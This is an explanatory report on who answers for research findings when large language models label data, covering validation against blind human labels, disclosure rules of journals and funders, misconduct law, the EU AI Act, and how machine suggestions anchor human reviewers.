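# Accountability when machines help label research data

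## How do research data get labels, and what do machines now do?

Annotation, or labelling, means assigning each item in a dataset to a category or value, so that researchers can count the items or use them to train or test a model. For example, a political scientist who wants to know whether online debate grew more hostile before an election can have someone read each post and mark it as hostile or not, then count the marks. People used to do this reading, but since about 2023 many researchers have used large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text that respond to written instructions. People still write the rules, check samples or correct the output. A finding may now rest on thousands or millions of labels that no person assigned, which raises the question of whether anyone can still answer for it by explaining how it came about and correcting it if it is wrong.

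### From raw material to finding

A labelling project starts with raw material such as posts, news articles, chat logs, satellite images or company reports. The researcher writes a codebook, which contains the definitions and rules that annotators apply to each item. Two or more annotators then label the same items independently, without seeing each other's answers, and the researcher computes inter-annotator agreement, which measures how often their labels match. Annotators may settle disagreements by discussion, by majority vote or by leaving the decision to a senior colleague. This produces reference labels, which many papers call gold labels or ground truth, and which researchers treat as correct when they judge other labels. Finally, the researcher uses the labels for downstream analysis, meaning counts, regressions or model tests.

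In social science a label is a measurement, and it depends on the instrument used. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) describes a label as a proxy, a means of identifying an abstract concept in a text. People must decide what the concept covers, and they decide differently. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compared the definitions of "protest" in four working codebooks. ACLED, a hand-coded dataset on violence and protest, requires at least three participants and excludes events at which the protesters are violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, sets no minimum size and includes both violent and online protests. An event described as "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" is therefore not a protest under ACLED's rules but may well be one under the Consortium's. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) cites a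 dataset on political violence in Pakistan that leaves out all non-violent protests. None of these definitions is the true one. Each suits the study its makers had in mind, and every label based on it reflects their judgement about the concept.

Halterman and Keith distinguish errors caused by an incomplete definition from errors caused by misapplying a sound one. Human annotators used to expose incomplete definitions early by asking questions, such as whether labour strikes count as protests or how many people must be present. A language model given only the word "protest" can return a plausible label for every article without exposing these gaps.

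People disagree about labels even when they have a codebook. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports on six annotators who labelled TikTok material as anti-immigrant or not. One applied the anti-immigrant label to 34–37% of items, while the others applied it to 16–29%. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, found that hate-speech labels varied with the annotator's first language and with whether the questions appeared on one screen or two, and that annotators became slightly less likely to flag a tweet as the task went on. A model's label may therefore differ from a person's for several reasons. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) lists three: the model is wrong, the person is wrong, or the text and the rule allow more than one defensible reading.

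### From student coders to language models

Until recently, researchers had two main sources of labels. They could train research assistants, often students, who tended to produce good labels but were expensive. Or they could pay crowd workers, people who do small tasks for small sums on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Crowd workers were cheaper and more flexible, but the quality of their labels was less certain. Many projects used both, with assistants labelling a small reference set and crowd workers labelling the bulk of the data. For datasets too large for either group, researchers used human labels to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new items. Machine labelling therefore predates chatbots, but these classifiers first needed many human labels for the specific question being studied.

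Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, reported that a general-purpose chatbot could label text without additional training. They gave ChatGPT, then running on gpt-3.5-turbo, 6,183 tweets and news articles and the codebook they had written for their research assistants. On average, it was about 25 percentage points more accurate than MTurk workers. Each label cost less than a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of the MTurk price.

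"Accuracy" in that result means agreement with trained political science students, measured only on texts that both students had labeled the same way. Even on these texts, ChatGPT's accuracy in deciding whether a text was relevant to a topic ranged from 59% to 83% across the four datasets. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed on 91% or 97% of items, depending on a setting that controls randomness, while two students agreed on 79%. This is evidence that ChatGPT is consistent, but a consistent model can still repeat its mistakes.

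Other researchers soon qualified the claim. In the title of a paper, Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan, Kardos and colleagues (2023) asked whether chatbots are reliable text annotators and answered "Sometimes". According to *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), nobody seriously disputes any longer that language models can label text at scale, and the dispute is now about what the labels mean. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) finds that the field still lacks established norms for checking such measurements.

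### How people and models divide the work

Hybrid annotation is any arrangement in which people and a model both contribute to the labels. Its common forms differ in what is left for people to do:

- The model suggests a label, known as a pre-annotation, and a person accepts or changes it. How much of the person's own judgement survives the suggestion is something that experiments have to settle.
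- The model labels the items on which its confidence is high, and the unsure cases go to people. Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues (2024), in *Hands-On Tutorial*, teach practitioners how to set the confidence threshold; most of them work for Toloka, a company in the labelling business.
- The model labels everything, and people check a sample. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), 34 MTurk workers labelled a random 1,000 election-related posts, about 1% of the data, under the same instructions as the models.
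- People write the codebook, and models do the rest. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) treats the model as a "synthetic coder" and locates the standard of correctness in the researcher's concept and rules, outside the model.

Projects mix these forms. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used a model to label chat messages, and the team then checked 560 of them without seeing the model's labels. A sample seemed too little for two sensitive categories, so two team members read every message the model had labelled as showing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages in the suicidal category and 82 of 133 in the violent one, and excluded the rest from the analyses.

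### A worked example

Suppose a team has 10,000 posts from an online debate and wants to know how many are hostile. A language model applies the team's codebook and labels 3,000 of them, or 30%, as hostile. The team also draws 500 posts at random and has trained people label them blind, without seeing the model's answers. The team uses these 500 posts, called the validation sample, to estimate the model's errors.

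| | People: hostile | People: not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: hostile | 110 | 45 | 155 |
| Model: not hostile | 10 | 335 | 345 |
| Total | 120 | 380 | 500 |

The model and the people agree on 110 + 335 = 445 of the 500 posts, or 89%. That figure makes the model look better than it is, because most posts are not hostile. A model that labelled every post "not hostile" would agree with the people on 380 posts, or 76%, without detecting any hostile ones.

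Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement to expect by chance, if each side kept its own overall rate of hostile labels but handed them out without reading the posts. In the sample the model labels 155 of 500 posts hostile, a rate of 0.31, and the people label 120, a rate of 0.24. By chance both would choose "hostile" for 0.31 × 0.24 = 0.0744 of the posts, and both would choose "not hostile" for 0.69 × 0.76 = 0.5244. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.5988. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the two sides actually cover:

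$$\kappa = \frac{0.89 - 0.5988}{1 - 0.5988} = \frac{0.2912}{0.4012} \approx 0.73$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The model that labels nothing hostile scores 0. Kappa compares two annotators at a time, so *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), which used a model as a third annotator alongside two people, reports a separate kappa for each pair.

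Kappa can be respectable even when the model's count is substantially wrong, which matters for this study. The model labels 31% of the sample hostile and the people label 24%, because only the model chose "hostile" in 45 of the disagreements and only the people did in the other 10. If the 55 disagreements had split 28 to 27 instead, agreement would still be 89% and kappa would be almost unchanged at 0.72, but the two rates would match to within a fraction of a percentage point. If the people are right, the team's headline figure of 30% is probably too high, and the team can use the validation sample to correct it.

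### What a check looks like in practice

A real study, *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman, 2026), closely resembles the invented one. The researchers examined 2.86 million posts from TikTok, Truth Social and Twitter/X during the 2024 US presidential election to find which of six forms of hostile rhetoric, including scapegoating and dehumanization, each post contained. Each form is fairly rare, so a small random sample would have held few examples. The researchers had one model, GPT-5, pick out likely cases, and they hid its picks from two trained annotators, who labelled independently. The average kappa between the annotators was 0.643 before they discussed their disagreements. After settling the disagreements they could and dropping the rest, the researchers had 600 reference labels, 100 for each form.

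They then tested five smaller models against these labels. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an average kappa of 0.588 and then labeled the whole collection. It found about 93% of the cases that people had confirmed, but about 30% of its positive labels were wrong when judged by the human labels, so it labels too much as hostile, like the model in the invented study. It gave six labels to each of 2.86 million posts, or about 17 million labels in total, compared with 600 that people checked. This is careful work by current standards, because the annotators did not see the machine's picks and the researchers tested whether their main structural findings hold up when the labels contain plausible errors. They also state that the 600 labels cannot be used to estimate how common hostile rhetoric is, since they had deliberately filled the set with positive cases.

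Other checks are much smaller. *r/ADHD* (2026), which used a model to tag themes in forum posts, drew 30 new posts for each round of checking. Only 4 of the 14 themes appeared in at least three posts, the study's minimum for reporting agreement, so the other ten had no individual agreement figures from that sample.

What the checkers can see also matters. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, used a model to classify research ideas from 11,683 papers and ideas written by other models. Two of the three researchers checked 150 items, and the average kappas between them and the model were 0.84, 0.81 and 0.93. According to the appendix, the two worked independently of each other, but they saw the model's labels and decided whether each was acceptable. The main text nevertheless describes the model as validated against independent human judgments.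 These kappas measure how often a person accepts a suggestion, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.588 of Gerard and colleagues, which came from a different kind of test.

### Responsibility, accountability and oversight

Suppose the invented study appears in a journal, and a critic shows that the model regularly labeled sarcasm as hostility. Who answers for the error depends on whether "answering" means responsibility or accountability. Responsibility lies with the person to whom the result, and any blame for it, can properly be attributed. Accountability is the obligation to correct the result and explain it to others who can check it and impose consequences, such as a journal that can retract the paper. Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person notice, correct or stop the machine's errors.

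When a scholar codes 200 articles by herself and publishes the result, the same person has read each text, can give her reason for each label, can change it, and is named on the paper.

When machines label data, these roles can fall to different people, or to nobody. The professor who signs the invented study is accountable for the 30%, though she may never have opened the file of posts. An assistant who labelled part of the validation sample was well placed to recognise sarcasm, but he worked without seeing the model's labels. Unless somebody later shows him the mismatches and lets him act on them, his work gives the team a statistic but doesn't let him oversee the labelling. No journal will ask him to explain the result either. Perhaps nobody had enough control or knowledge to be fairly held responsible for a wrong label on one of the 9,500 posts outside the sample. Ethicists call this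 a responsibility gap. The professor's accountability does not close it, because she can owe the journal an explanation she cannot give.

A research team can oversee its labeling well without being accountable for it. The team may inspect every label carefully but not publish the codebook, the prompt or the validation sample. Nobody outside the team can then check the labels, even if they are excellent.

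## Whom do journals, funders and the law hold responsible for machine-made labels?

The main rules on AI in research place responsibility for a wrong label on the researchers who publish it. A tool cannot be an author, so the professor who publishes the hypothetical study is responsible for all 10,000 labels. The rules differ much more on what she must disclose about the labelling, and few specify whether she must check it.

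### Journals, funders and review organisations

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations that many medical journals follow. Its *Use of AI by Authors* holds humans responsible for any submitted material that involved AI, because a chatbot cannot be responsible for accuracy or integrity. In a companion page, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the ICMJE asks users to name the tool and its purpose. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, took the same position on responsibility early. COPE (2023) holds authors fully responsible even for the parts of a paper that a tool produced, and liable for any breach of publication ethics. Frontiers, a large open-access publisher, repeats the principle in *Be transparent*, part of its guidance on overseeing AI in research.

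Guidance also comes from outside publishing. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), now in their third version, offer non-binding advice for researchers, research organisations and funders. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. All four publish systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the research on one question.

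| Source | Who answers | What researchers should disclose | Is labelling mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Human authors | Whether and how they used AI, in the cover letter and the paper | No |
| COPE | Authors, fully | Which tool, and how, in the Methods section if it helped collect or analyse data | No |
| Frontiers, *Be transparent* | The researcher | Tool and version, task, stage of the work, what the AI did not do | No |
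| European Commission | Researchers | Tools they used "substantially"; prompts and outputs where relevant | No |
| Flemyng and colleagues | Authors of the review | Any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", with version, date, purpose, justification, validation and limitations | Not by name, but study eligibility and data extraction are |

Labelling fits easily under COPE's "collection and analysis of data", but less well under the ICMJE's wording, which deals mainly with generated text and images. The ICMJE tells authors to review and edit AI-generated content carefully. That instruction is clear for a paragraph of prose, but the ICMJE does not specify whether authors with 10,000 labelled posts should read every post or check a sample.

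Frontiers tells researchers not to delegate scientific judgement to an AI tool. If deciding that a post is hostile counts as scientific judgement, the invented study breaks this rule, however openly the team describes its method. But the judgement may instead lie in writing the codebook and deciding whether the model applies it well enough, in which case the team has delegated only the application. *Be transparent* doesn't settle which reading is right. It gives a verification method for six kinds of output, including citations, code and statistical claims, but not for classification. The nearest entry is "interpretation", for which Frontiers recommends regenerating the output two or three times to see whether it is stable, and then criticising it. Stability is a poor test of a label because a model can make the same mistake every time.

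The publisher's template disclosure ends with a statement that named people checked all outputs. A team that checked 500 of 10,000 labels cannot truthfully sign that statement and has to write its own.

The European Commission asks for disclosure only when a use is substantial. This can include using generative AI as a method or to interpret data analysis, but not basic editorial help. Any natural reading of "method" includes labelling a whole dataset. The Commission also warns that because these models are opaque, cross-validation is important in automated data analysis, where their responses can shape the conclusions. But it does not expect a person to examine every label. In a note on oversight, it says human intervention in every decision of a system is often neither possible nor desirable.

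Funders could ask about labelling before it starts. The European Commission recommends that funders have applicants explain how they will use generative AI in the proposed research. An applicant could then have to justify a plan to check the machine's labels on 500 posts while there is still money to check more.

The joint position on systematic reviews comes closest to a rule for labelling, because deciding whether a study is eligible for a review means assigning it to a category. Flemyng and colleagues allow authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour of the review. Authors should report the planned use in their protocol, justify it with evidence about the tool's performance, and test the tool on their own material if that evidence leaves doubt. They should also declare any financial interest in the tool and, where practical, publish the prompts and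 outputs.

In the statement, Flemyng and colleagues allow for human error. When one person screens abstracts alone, as often happens in rapid reviews, the estimated risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study is 13%, and they suggest that AI as a second screener could reduce it. Under their standard, the professor in the invented study would have to report how the model performed on the validation sample and how its known weaknesses affect the 30%. But the standard covers only reviews for the four organisations, so a political scientist who counts hostile posts does not have to follow it.

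### When does an unchecked label become misconduct?

In the United States, a federal regulation separates misconduct from error in much health research. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024, 42 CFR Part 93) applies to all research funded by the National Institutes of Health and other parts of the Public Health Service, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*. Studies without this funding fall outside the regulation, although other funders and universities have their own misconduct rules.

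Misconduct under the regulation means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication is inventing data, and falsification is, broadly, misrepresenting what the research did or found. A finding of misconduct also requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and departed significantly from the accepted practices of the research community. ACRP's *Modernizing the Handling of Research Misconduct* (2026) explains that the revised rule now defines these three states of mind. Institutions must apply the revised rule to any allegation they receive on or after January 1, 2026.

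Of the three, recklessness is the state of mind most likely to matter for unchecked labels. In ordinary legal usage it means going ahead in spite of a known risk. Every measurement carries a risk that some values are wrong, so the relevant risk here has to be that the paper misrepresents the research. Variations on the invented study suggest where the line runs:

- The professor writes that trained people validated the labels, and nobody did. She knows that she has described a check that never took place. This is the clearest case of misconduct, even if every label happens to be right.
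- An assistant warns her that the model marks sarcasm as hostility. She publishes the 30% without looking into the warning or mentioning it. She knew of a specific risk and ignored it, so an investigator could reasonably argue that she was reckless.
- She publishes the machine's labels and states plainly that no person checked them. Readers get a weak measurement with an accurate description of it, which is hard to call falsification.
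- Trained people label 500 posts blind and she reports the result, but the sample happens to contain too few sarcastic posts to expose the problem. This is honest error.

The hardest case to judge is a researcher who checked nothing, wrote nothing about checking, and had heard only that models make mistakes. The ICMJE warns every author that AI output can be incorrect, incomplete or biased. If such a general warning counted as knowledge of a risk, almost anyone who used a model without checking its output would be reckless. The regulation also requires a departure from accepted practice. *Validating LLMs in social science* found that the field has no established norms for checking such labels, so an investigator would struggle to show which practice she had departed from. This is one interpretation of the regulation, and an investigator could read it more strictly.

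Honest error is a complete defense to a charge of misconduct. According to guidance from the federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2025), an act can look like misconduct and still be an honest mistake. The office had proposed defining honest error as "a mistake made in good faith" (National Law Review, *Research Misconduct ORI Issues Final Rule Modernized and Streamlined Regulations*), but the final rule leaves the term undefined. A professor who can produce the prompt, the labels and the results of the blind check is in a much better position to show good faith. Under the revised rule, a researcher's refusal to hand over research records is itself evidence of misconduct, according to a summary by the law firm Hinckley Allen, *ORI Issues Final Revisions to 2005 PHS Research Misconduct Regulations*.

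Researchers must still correct honest mistakes. Frontiers makes them responsible for correcting the record, by retraction if necessary, when they discover an error that AI helped cause. Journals can also act where the federal rule doesn't apply. Under the ICMJE's recommendations, failure to disclose AI use may require corrective action and may in some circumstances count as misconduct, even if the labels were accurate.

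### Where the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act explicitly covers annotation but rarely applies to research teams. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage their training, validation and test data properly, and it lists annotation and labelling among the preparation steps they must govern. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself), override the output and stop the system.

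Neither article applies to ordinary academic labelling, such as marking which posts are hostile so that researchers can count them for a study, because the Act does not class this as a high-risk use.

Article 2(6) separately exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A classifier that a university builds for one study would qualify, but a commercial chatbot would not, because its maker built it for general use. The maker keeps whatever duties the Act imposes, but the professor who uses the chatbot to count hostile posts still has no duties under Articles 10 and 14.

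The legal position changes if the labels are used outside the study. A company that used them to train a hiring tool would have to meet the requirements in Article 10 of the EU AI Act for how the annotators, human or machine, had produced them. Those requirements do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

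Data protection law, by contrast, applies to the professor now. The European Commission tells researchers not to give other people's personal data to an external AI system without consent, though it notes that another lawful basis may exist. Posts by identifiable users are personal data, so the team needs to establish whether it has consent or another lawful basis before it sends any to a commercial model.

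### Does disclosure let anyone check?

A paper can disclose everything that the ICMJE and COPE ask for and still give readers no way to judge its labels. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), the author, who founded a company that analyses AI conversations for brands, used an AI assistant to screen and annotate the records. The paper discloses that no human independently annotated them and that the author did not fix the model's configuration in a way that would let others repeat the work. A frozen table and a codebook document the labels, and the author warns that these do not replace human validation. The paper is open about these limits but does not estimate how many labels are wrong.

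UC OSPO Network's *Who Did the Thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models between 2024 and 2026. Authors routinely named the model but almost never recorded which analytical approaches it had suggested, or which suggestions they had accepted, revised or rejected. These findings come from the abstract of a talk that also promotes a tool for recording such decisions, so the speakers have an interest in reporting this gap.

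Some journals ask for material that a critic could use. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* reserves the right to request prompts and outputs. PJOHNS, a smaller medical journal, asks in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence* for the full prompt, the date and time of the query, and the tool's version when AI carries out analytical work. A global standard may follow. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) describes an international consultation supported by COPE and the publishers' association STM. Draft principles from the International Science Council (2026) would have authors explain how AI may have influenced their results, and would distinguish minor assistance from contributions that replace a researcher's decisions. Machine labelling is the second kind, because every label replaces a decision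 a person would otherwise have made.

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) argues that publishers' central mistake is to assume that more detailed reporting brings more integrity. It says that vague and demanding requirements have led researchers to hide their use of AI and have done little for reproducibility. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* argues that researchers should also have to explain why they trust a system they cannot inspect. It rejects a comparison between disclosing AI and disclosing a funding source, because handing a task to a model is a choice of method.

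The worry about burden is reasonable where authors must reconstruct months of conversations with a chatbot. It is less reasonable for labelling, because a script that sends 10,000 posts to a model can save a row of data for each one as it runs. The demand for a justification is harder to meet, because a list of tools isn't enough, but a validation sample gives authors some evidence for their choice.

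### A record for each label

In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, December 2026), Trattner points out that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. He proposes that researchers keep a short record during their work so that others can check those choices. He is mainly concerned that AI now helps researchers decide what to study.

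People who write an account of their work afterwards can tidy up their reasons without meaning to. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends recording the path to a result as the work proceeds, instead of constructing a plausible explanation once it is finished. Its proposed record also identifies the people who took responsibility for each result.

In a labelling project, the choices that need checking number in the thousands. Applied to single labels, the idea would produce something like this for one sarcastic post in the invented validation sample:

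| Field | Example entry | What a critic can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Post and codebook version | Post 4,217, codebook 3 | Which rules applied at the time |
| Model, version, settings and date | One fixed version, run on March 3 | Whether the same model labelled every post |
| Prompt | The full text sent with the post | Whether the model received the whole codebook |
| Machine label | Hostile | What the model decided before anyone intervened |
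| Human label and annotator | Not hostile, annotator B | Who can explain the disagreement |
| Did the annotator see the machine's label first? | No | Whether the two labels are independent |
| Final label, and who changed it | Not hostile, changed by the professor on March 20 | Who made the last decision |

If the team saves only the final label, the professor's correction erases the model's mistake, and nobody can calculate how often the model was wrong or in which direction. The field that records what the annotator saw is just as important, because without it a reader could mistake an accepted suggestion, like those in the study by Chen and colleagues, for independent agreement.

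For the 9,500 posts outside the sample, the human fields stay empty, and a good record shows this. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system for recording AI-assisted research in which the software never infers that someone has approved a piece of work. Each piece has one of seven states, including "not reviewed", "reviewed by a model" and "accepted by a person". A second model's approval counts as acceptance only if a researcher has authorised that model to accept work, and the record then also names the researcher. In the invented study, such a system would show 9,500 labels as not reviewed, which is more informative than a sentence about "human oversight" in the Methods section, but it could not show how carefully a person read a post before accepting its label.

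### When the model changes or disappears

Even a complete record may not allow anyone to run the labelling again. Companies usually keep their commercial models on their own servers, and researchers pay for access without getting a copy. The company can change the model without changing its name, or withdraw it. A critic might send the same posts and prompt to the service a year later and get 26% of them labelled hostile, where the professor got 30%. The critic cannot tell from the two percentages whether the model has changed, its answers vary from run to run, or the professor made a mistake.

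In *Replication for Language Models* (2024), Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeatedly gave the same tasks to language models and crowd workers over many months. The models could be very accurate, but their performance often varied more than the researchers considered acceptable, and the variation affected results computed from the labels. In many cases the researchers could not rerun the earlier work. They recommend open models that researchers can download, store in a fixed version and run themselves.

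In *Stay traceable*, Frontiers asks researchers to keep prompts, model names, version numbers and dates of use. These records identify the model, but if it is commercial, they help a replicator only while the company still offers that version. A stored copy of an open model is better protection because it remains usable, though it may label less accurately than the best commercial model. The team has to decide whether keeping the model available is worth the possible loss of accuracy.

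Labels can still be checked after the model that made them is retired. If the team publishes the posts, the codebook and the labels, a critic can draw 200 posts, have trained people label them without seeing the model's labels, and estimate the error rate. That tests whether the labels are right, which for most purposes is more useful than testing whether the model would repeat them. But the critic needs the posts, and privacy law or a platform's terms may prevent the team from sharing them. A critic who has neither the model nor the posts has to rely on the team's own account of how accurate the labels are.

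### The case for declining

Some researchers see these problems as a reason not to use generative AI at all. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, published its *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026) in October. The statement makes non-use the default for the lab's own work. The lab argues that generative AI has become a scientific instrument as well as an object of study, because researchers now use it to classify text and annotate data. It asks how researchers can be transparent and accountable when the instrument is opaque, commercial and continually changing, and how much confidence a finding deserves once the model behind it is no longer available.

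The lab also objects to the technology's environmental harm, its exploitation of labour and the concentration of power in a few companies. It concedes that some uses may have legitimate research value, but it expects the user to justify them. Members should write down why they want to use a model and look for other ways to do the task, including help from colleagues. The lab is more open to generating code when the researcher has already set the design.

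Others accept the risks and rely on supervision. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that scientists who use AI systems capable of independent research must oversee them carefully, disclose what the systems contributed, and answer questions from other scientists and the public. Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, asks authors to describe AI tools in the Methods section as rigorously as any other research instrument. Ntampaka (2026) writes in *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* that a record of prompts and validation steps helps later researchers understand how a team reached its results.

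For labelling, comparing the model to an instrument is a good reply to the charge of opacity, provided that somebody has tested the model. Researchers cannot see inside a human annotator's head either, and they judge annotators by comparing their labels with those of others. A critic can examine more of the work of a model whose labels have passed a blind check on a random sample, with the texts and labels open to inspection, than that of a student coder whose individual decisions nobody kept. This reply does not apply to a commercial model with no validation sample, as in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*. It also does not answer the lab's objections about labour, energy and corporate power, because documenting the labels changes none of these.

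## Does reviewing a machine's suggestion preserve human judgment?

The professor in the invented study could answer her critics by having people review all 10,000 labels and accept or change each one. She could then truthfully say that people had checked every output, and her records would show a human decision for each one. The value of those decisions depends on whether a reviewer who clicks "accept" has judged the post. In several experiments, people who saw a machine's suggestion gave noticeably different labels from people who saw none.

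Reviewers can undercorrect, by leaving a wrong suggestion in place, or overcorrect, by changing a right one. Neither rate alone is enough to judge a reviewer, because someone who accepts every suggestion never overcorrects and someone who rejects every suggestion never undercorrects.

### Why a suggestion changes the answer

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of people who work with automated aids in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output, leads to two kinds of error when the aids are imperfect. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as when a reviewer accepts the label "hostile" for a friendly joke. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the aid did not flag it, such as when a reviewer passes over a threat that the model labelled "not hostile".

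The review gives attention a central role in automation bias. People with several tasks attend less to the one a machine already seems to be handling. Both experts and novices showed this bias, and neither training nor instructions prevented it, so a team cannot rely on telling its reviewers to be careful.

Anchoring is the influence of a first suggestion on a later judgement, whether the suggestion comes from a person or a machine. Without a suggestion, a reviewer asks which category fits the post, but one who sees a label first asks whether that label is correct and considers the others only if it is not, according to psychological research cited by Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*. Where the codebook allows more than one defensible answer, the suggested one will often seem good enough.

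Survey researchers met this problem long before chatbots in dependent verification, where one person assigns codes to written survey answers and a second person checks them with the first person's codes in view. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) apply four principles from that work to machine suggestions. People try to save mental effort, and they use rules of thumb instead of weighing each case. Their liking for a source, or trust in it, can override their reasoning. They also expect a suggestion to have some logic behind it, so they give a wrong one too much credit.

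### What suggestions did to crowd workers' labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of reviewing a machine's suggestions on human judgment in a study with 410 paid online annotators. Their main material was 200 quotations from community discussions in New York City about health resources and vaccine decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic. Community workers had written the codebook of 20 labels, including mistrust of vaccines and not wanting to catch the virus. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

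Each person worked under one of four conditions. A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw labels from GPT-4, either as a list headed "Suggested tags", as the same list with a heading that attributed it to AI, or as highlights already on the form. The researchers then calculated what share of GPT-4's labels people had also chosen.

| People who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
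|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

At the usual threshold of three, the overlap roughly doubled. The overlap was above 80% whether or not the heading mentioned AI. This fits anchoring better than a special trust in machines, although some workers may have guessed where the unattributed list came from. The highlighted labels had the strongest effect on unanimity, and all five people chose 38% of them. Suggestions from a second model, Llama 3.1, also raised the overlap, but only to 65%.

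Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers included test questions that nearly everyone had agreed on in an earlier exercise, and people failed about 12% of them, with no significant difference between the groups. The suggestions also didn't save time. An annotation took an average of 54 seconds without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's labels. Some of the extra time probably went on an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were, so these times are better evidence that the suggestions didn't speed people up than that they slowed them down.

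The New York annotators who had help also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community, even as their labels moved towards the model's. The professor therefore couldn't treat her reviewers' confidence as evidence that they had checked the labels well.

The change was large enough to alter a finding. In the control group's labels, "basing decisions on data" appeared in 4 of the 200 quotations and was the least common personal motivation for getting vaccinated. In the labels from people who saw GPT-4's list, it appeared in 19 and tied for second. A health department relying on the second count might plan a campaign around statistics, even though members of the community rarely mentioned them by the first count.

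The experiment does not establish which count is right. In a preliminary exercise, agreement among workers from the same pool was only low to medium, and a model may pick up something in a quotation that five strangers miss. But even if the model's reading is better, the second set of labels depends on the model much more than a reader would assume on learning that five people had labelled every quotation.

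### Why assisted labels flatter the model

Teams often use human labels to score a model, commonly with a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of the model's positive labels that are right, with recall, the share of the true positives that the model finds. If TP is the number of posts the model rightly calls hostile, FP the number it wrongly calls hostile, and FN the number of hostile posts it misses, then

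$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1. In the invented study's validation sample, the model has 110 true positives, 45 false positives and 10 misses, so its F1 is 220 / 275 = 0.80.

Schroeder and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 labels for 200 quotations against two sets of human labels. GPT-4's F1 averaged 0.47 across the 20 labels when compared with the control group's answers, and 0.79 when compared with those of people who had seen its suggestions. For one label, trust and relationships in community organisations, F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82. Llama 3.1's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when compared with the answers of people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

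This kind of evaluation is circular because the model's labels influence the answers used to score it. In the invented study, suppose the 500 posts go to reviewers who can see the model's labels, instead of to people working blind. Suppose they correct 17 of its 55 mistakes (14 posts it wrongly labeled hostile and 3 hostile posts it missed) and leave its other labels unchanged.

| | Blind labels | Reviewed labels |
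|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the team can see | 55 | 17 |
| Agreement with the model | 89% | 96.6% |
| The model's F1 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Posts labelled hostile by people | 24% | 28.8% |

The 38 mistakes the reviewers missed now count as successes. If the reviewers had corrected nothing, the model would have scored a perfect 1, so less careful reviewing produces a better score. The team would also miss the problem with its headline figure, because the model labels 31% of the sample hostile, which is well above the blind figure of 24% but close to 28.8%.

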